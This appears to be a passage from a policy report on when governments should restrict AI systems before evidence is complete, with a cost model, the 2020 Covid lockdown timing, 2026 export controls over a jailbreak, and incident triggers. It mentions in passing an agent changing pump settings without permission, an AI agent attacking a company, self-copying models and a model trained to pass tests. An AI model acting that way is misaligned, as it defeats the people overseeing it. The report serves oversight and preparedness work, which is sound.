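A minister could read this note in under a minute, but might still take 54 in 200 to mean that about a quarter of water companies are in trouble. The adviser who delivers it should explain that the figure comes from a simulation and ask the minister to say back what it means. The "disputed" line lists who holds each view, so the minister can take into account that the developer has a stake in the answer.

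A second page would set out the options. Water companies could keep the agent running with a person approving every change, cut off its access to the pumps but let it go on planning repairs, or stop using it altogether. The adviser would note each option's drawbacks and how long it would take to carry out. Cutting off access, for example, might take two hours and leave night-shift engineers adjusting pumps by hand.

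If the minister can wait until Thursday, the advice can stop there. If the minister has to decide on Tuesday and asks for a recommendation, the adviser could add one sentence: "We recommend cutting off the agent's access to the pumps until 8 a.m. on Thursday, except at companies without enough engineers to run them by hand."

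## Acting before the evidence is complete

A minister who cuts off the pump agent's access on Tuesday acts two days before the developer finishes searching its logs. If the danger turns out to be small, engineers will have needlessly adjusted pumps by hand for two nights. If the minister waits and the danger is real, some districts may lose pressure on Wednesday. Better advice can't remove the risk of choosing wrongly, because nobody has the missing evidence yet. But officials can estimate how long a test is worth waiting for.

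### When a test is worth waiting for

Suppose someone claims that an AI model is dangerous, and testers can settle the question in *T* days. Officials can restrict the model now and lift the restriction if the claim proves false, or leave it running and restrict it only if the claim proves true. After *T* days they will know the answer either way, so the choice depends on what happens in between. Comparing the two takes four more numbers:

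- *p*, the chance that the claim is true
- *H*, the net harm that a restriction avoids each day if the claim is true, after subtracting the benefits that users lose
- *C*, the daily cost of restricting a model that is safe
- *K*, the one-off cost of a wrong restriction, such as cancelled contracts or lost trust, which is the same however short the restriction is.

If the claim is true, acting now avoids *HT* of harm. If it is false, acting now costs *CT* + *K*. Weighting each by its probability, acting now is better when

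*pHT* > (1 − *p*)(*CT* + *K*)

Take *p* = 0.2, *H* = 9, *C* = 1 and *K* = 20, with the costs in millions of pounds. The expected loss from waiting, on the left side, is 1.8*T*, and the expected loss from acting, on the right, is 0.8*T* + 16. The two are equal when *T* is 16 days. If the test takes 20 days, the expected loss is £36 million from waiting and £32 million from acting, so officials should act. If testers find a way to finish in three days, the expected loss is £5.4 million from waiting and £18.4 million from acting, so officials should wait. Choosing correctly with the slow test reduces the expected loss by £4 million, while switching to the fast test reduces it by more than £26 million further.

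The break-even point depends heavily on how likely the claim is to be true:

| Chance that the claim is true | Act now if the test takes longer than |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | Never act early |
| 15% | 34 days |
| 20% | 16 days |
| 30% | 7 days |
| 50% | 2.5 days |
| 80% | 14 hours |

The length of the test matters only because of the one-off cost, *K*. If *K* is zero, officials should act whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). This favours cheap measures that are easy to reverse. Suppose that having a person approve every pump change costs £100,000 a day, has no one-off cost and prevents £6 million of harm a day if the agent is dangerous. The measure is worth taking if the chance of danger is above about 1.6%, so officials could order it even if they think the agent is probably safe.

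The calculation assumes that the test gives a definite and correct answer, that the restriction works fully from the first hour, and that officials learn nothing useful before day *T*. Real tests often leave doubt, and a restriction that blocks only half the harm halves *H*. Officials also have to express lost water, lost income and perhaps lost lives in one unit. Graham Medley, who co-chaired Britain's epidemic modellers, argues that scientists can't do this for them. He writes in *A consensus of evidence* that "everybody has a different rate of exchange" between jobs, freedom and health. Advisers can therefore estimate *p* and *T*, but a minister has to answer for the values of *H*, *C* and *K*. The public reaction to a disaster is easy to leave out of *H*. Egan and colleagues warn that a catastrophe could turn people against useful AI as well, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and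 Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power.

The answer changes most when harm grows, as it would if an agent were copying itself or criminals were sharing a jailbreak. If the harm starts at £9 million a day and doubles every three days, the break-even time for a claim with a 20% chance of being true falls from 16 days to about six. A claim with only a 5% chance of being true would never justify early action against constant harm, but it does against harm growing at this rate if the test takes more than about 13 days. These figures still understate the harm from delay, because the calculation stops on day *T*, when a government that has waited must deal with a much larger problem than the one it first heard about.

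### The doubling time in March 2020

In March 2020, SAGE, the group advising British ministers on Covid-19, underestimated how fast the harm was growing. On 5 March it supported asking people with symptoms and their households to stay at home, starting within one to two weeks, with social isolation measures to follow roughly two weeks after that, according to *Thirteenth meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 5th March 2020* (2020). On 13 March it found that data was reaching the modellers five to seven days late, so Britain had more cases than it had expected and might be further into the epidemic. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) records that the group still believed the country was on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory", so it did not change its estimate of how fast the epidemic was growing.

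On 16 March SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five to six days (*SAGE 16 minutes* (2020)), and two days later it still considered five to seven days reasonable (*SAGE 17 minutes* (2020)). On 20 March its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, revised this in *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), putting the doubling time of intensive care cases at three to five days. By 23 March, the day Britain locked down, SAGE had narrowed this to three to four days (*SAGE 18 minutes* (2020)). Michael Gove, a cabinet minister, gave the public the new figure on 27 March. Peston (2020), in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*, recalls that the government's forecasts had started from five days, and that Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, had told him 4.3 days on 17 March.

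A difference of two days sounds small, but it compounds:

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks | Current cases compared with data six days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0-fold | 25-fold | 4.0 times as many |
| 4 days | 3.4-fold | 11-fold | 2.8 times as many |
| 5 days | 2.6-fold | 7-fold | 2.3 times as many |
| 6 days | 2.2-fold | 5-fold | 2.0 times as many |

The last column shows how the data lag and the wrong doubling time made each other worse. A modeller who knew the figures were six days old, but thought cases were doubling every five days, would multiply them by 2.3. If cases were doubling every three days, the right multiplier was 4. According to Science|Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths* (2020), Ferguson later told MPs that "we, frankly, had underestimated how far into the epidemic" the country was.

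Some people blame the way the modellers combined their results. The HuffPost opinion piece *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy* argues that a slow estimate from Imperial College dominated the group and that better figures took a long time to reach policymakers. The modellers have since improved how they average their models.

More precise data would have come too late to help. On 18 March SAGE expected to wait two to three weeks for reliable evidence on whether the existing measures were working, and expected severe pressure on hospitals within the same period. It concluded that if more measures were necessary, "it would be better to act early". Two days later the modellers thought London would very likely run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month even if new measures began that day, but said they could not meaningfully model what those measures would achieve. Pellis,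 Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, highlight this combination of a short doubling time and a long delay before interventions take effect. Evans (2021), in *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, argues that early action was impossible as long as it depended on data that could not arrive in time, and that expert judgement should play a larger part in such cases.

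The wrong doubling time cannot explain the whole delay, though. SAGE advised more social distancing "as soon as possible" on 16 March, when it still estimated that infections were doubling every five to six days. Even with a doubling time of five days, infections would grow 2.6-fold in a week, so ministers had reason to hurry whether the true figure was three days or five.

In June 2020 Ferguson told MPs that locking down a week earlier would have cut the final death toll "by at least a half", according to Research Professional News' *Kit Yates says ‘some opinions or estimates that might have been valid’*. People had already begun to stay at home, so the estimated reduction was smaller than fivefold growth might suggest. On the weekend before the lockdown, 80–90% fewer people passed through London's transport hubs. The health department replied that its data in early March had been limited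 and that its approach had evolved with the science.

Medley agrees that the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented more deaths in the first wave, but adds that a smaller first wave would have made later waves larger and more likely. In his view, science cannot determine whether the lockdown was too late, and a good decision can turn out badly. He is right that the death toll alone doesn't show whether ministers decided well. But we can still judge their decision to wait by what they knew on 16 March, and by then their own advisers had told them to move quickly.

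### The June 2026 export controls

Officials who restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June had even less time, about a day between Amazon's warning and the order. They could be almost certain that a jailbreak existed. The relevant *p* is the chance that the jailbreak gave ordinary users the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, since one that unlocks only routine work does little harm.

Nobody has published figures for the costs, but with the invented ones above, the case for acting early depended heavily on how long a conclusive test would take. If it would have taken 18 days, as long as the controls lasted, officials needed to think the claim at least 19% likely to justify acting before the result. The threshold was 46% for a three-day test and 70% for a one-day test.

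The case for acting early rests mostly on the size of the possible harm. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, and that the government needed time to strengthen its defences before models that powerful spread. Switching off a model can't undo a successful attack on a bank. Officials described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). They thought Anthropic was dismissing the problem, but in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve it.

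Trust was already low. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get Mythos, and later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company whose access Anthropic cut off at the government's request was a global telecoms firm. This history could reasonably make officials doubt Anthropic's assurances, but it didn't show what the jailbreak could do.

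The case against restricting Fable 5 starts with *H*. If other models on sale could do the same things, attackers would use those instead, and the restriction would prevent very little harm even if Amazon's report was accurate. Anthropic made this argument to officials before the order. The officials could have checked it the same day by running Amazon's tasks on GPT-5.5, although harder tasks would have needed a separate test.

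The order also did a lot of harm. It cut off Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users and took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence, although Amazon had tested only Fable 5. Fortune describes politicians in Europe calling the shutdown a wake-up call, and one person told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because US courts have treated published code as protected speech. If the government lost a court case over the order, it might find it harder to act in a more serious incident.

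On the public evidence, the order is hard to justify in the form it took, mainly because both sides had less disruptive options. Anthropic might have sent all security-related requests to a weaker model for a few days, as it now does with requests that its new classifier blocks, while testers tried the harder tasks. The government could have asked for this instead of a complete withdrawal, and Anthropic could have offered it. Sources who spoke to Axios made a similar criticism, that the government hastily used "a blunt instrument" instead of a scalpel. The later finding that weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report doesn't prove that the order was unjustified, because officials didn't have it on 12 June.

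### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials who have to estimate *p*, *H*, *C* and *K* under time pressure may choose the values that support what they already want to do. They can reduce this temptation by agreeing on triggers before any incident. A trigger is a rule that a particular observation will lead to a particular action. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the US government define triggers for activating its AI emergency plans. On 13 March 2020, only ten days before the UK's lockdown, SAGE asked its modellers for something similar, including when to begin and end new measures.

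AI companies already use triggers in their frontier safety policies: they promise particular safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a Chinese version from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory. They point out that these policies fit the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and monitoring. The later phases, response and recovery, need triggers based on events because the model is already in use by then.

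Event triggers that work are difficult to write. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. Five cases called for a coordinated response, two for an alert and three for no action. The criteria worked well for a sudden, severe event such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Some events, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or the theft of a model's weights, trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, as a single case of smallpox does under the health regulations.

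Slow or scattered harm was more difficult. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. If officials assessed each image separately, none might meet the threshold for a severe incident, so Gomez and colleagues group events with a common cause. Grouping doesn't help when harm is constant. For example, roughly 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger set off by any such harm would always be active, and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses.

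A common objection to triggers is that people will argue about them when they matter most. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares AI thresholds with those in climate negotiations, where disagreement over where a threshold lies can block joint action. AI developers publish different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Vague wording can also cause disputes. The EU AI Act counts certain breaches of fundamental rights obligations as serious incidents, but an engineer can't search a log for such a breach. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which use measures such as whether a computer failure affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts over 24 hours.

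Exact numbers are easier to game. A company that must report a failure after 24 hours has a reason to restart the system briefly at hour 23. A developer that knows the test could train its model to pass it without making the model safer. Commercial pressure also weakens promises that a company can change on its own. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures that others can verify.

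These objections are strongest against triggers that automatically lead to highly disruptive measures. A better trigger for the pump agent might be an independent team seeing it change settings without permission in at least three of ten runs. Water companies would then approve every change by hand for 72 hours, or longer if officials renewed the rule. One named body would decide whether the agent had met the condition, using scenarios the developer hadn't seen. A false alarm would cause little disruption, so the developer would have less reason to fight it, and a minister would still decide whether to cut off the agent entirely. Ministers should also be free to act even if the agent hasn't met the condition, or the trigger could become an excuse for waiting.

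### Planning by capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments start planning from what they must be able to do in a crisis, instead of trying to predict which crisis will come. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Even without knowing how likely an unreleased model is to copy itself onto rented computers, a government can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would use to have the computers switched off.

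Their pilot, from August 2026, covered loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each, the team chose three yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that fitted the different combinations. The team did this to prevent one kind of threat from dominating the list. In an earlier American exercise, for example, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

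The result was a grid of 65 government capabilities and 28 scenarios. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each pairing, a rater judges whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. Officials can use the completed grid to look for capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much damage, or that matter only in the worst ones.

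The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the findings are very tentative. Governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, which suggests that a government with most of them might still fail. Existing institutions seemed better able to cope with biological and cyber threats. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities. But when the team counted only actions that would decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model.

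These figures reflect the judgement of a few researchers who chose the scenarios and the scores. A complete grid has 1,820 pairings, so scoring it with several raters would take thousands of judgements. The pilot also assumed a competent government without checking what any real one can do. Most importantly for a minister, Mengesha and colleagues deliberately set no triggers, so their method can help a government decide which measures to prepare but not when to use them.

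Planning by capabilities therefore complements triggers. In the waiting calculation, a permanent testing team shortens *T*, and the power to block a single feature instead of the whole product lowers *C* and *K*. A government with neither has to choose between a slow test and a broad restriction, whatever triggers it has written down.

### Where evidence gets stuck

Exercises should show whether these preparations work. CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour simulation with more than 50 experts at a Microsoft office in Virginia. Participants practised responding to an attack on a system that used AI and looked for ways to improve information sharing between companies and government. CISA used the lessons in a playbook it published for companies and agencies in January 2025.

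The exercise was mainly designed for attacks on AI systems, but in the Hugging Face breach an AI system was the attacker. The exercise also put the people who needed to talk to each other in the same building. In July 2026 Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it, and OpenAI's on-call staff had seen the 27 June alert but had not stopped the test. An exercise in which everyone already knows whom to ask can't reveal delays like these.

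In a 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no agreement on the best warning signs that people are losing control of a model. Detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, and outside evaluators checked only a limited part of these. The industry also had no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency, so a worrying result could stay inside a company because nobody was responsible for passing it on.

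| Where evidence gets stuck | Who describes the problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| With employees who don't know whom in government to tell | Wasil and colleagues, in an invented scenario | A hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency |
| Inside the developer, with little outside checking | Somani and colleagues | Agreed warning signs, escalation rules and regular drills |
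| In separate minor reports that nobody connects | Gomez and colleagues | Grouping reports that share a cause |
| At an agency that receives a report but can't act on it | Mengesha and colleagues | A lead institution for each type of crisis, chosen in advance |

Gomez and colleagues found that these problems build on one another. If nobody collects the data, officials can't measure the harm, and a trigger that depends on that measurement will never activate. A government that writes triggers first may therefore believe it is prepared when it isn't.

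A more realistic drill would make people decide before they have all the evidence. Organisers could start at 5 p.m. on a Friday by giving officials a claim that has perhaps a 20% chance of being true. The developer's engineer could ignore the first two calls, and a contradictory test result could arrive on Saturday. Organisers would record when each person learned each fact, and whether officials who had restricted the model were willing to lift the restriction when the evidence changed.

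Real incidents can provide the same information if someone keeps a record. Egan and colleagues recommend a permanent system for reviewing AI incidents afterwards. Reviewers could compare the probabilities officials wrote down during an incident with what proved true. If claims that officials rated at 20% turned out to be true half the time, officials were waiting too long. With the figures used earlier, they should have acted without waiting whenever a test would take more than two and a half days, but their 20% estimate put that threshold at 16 days.
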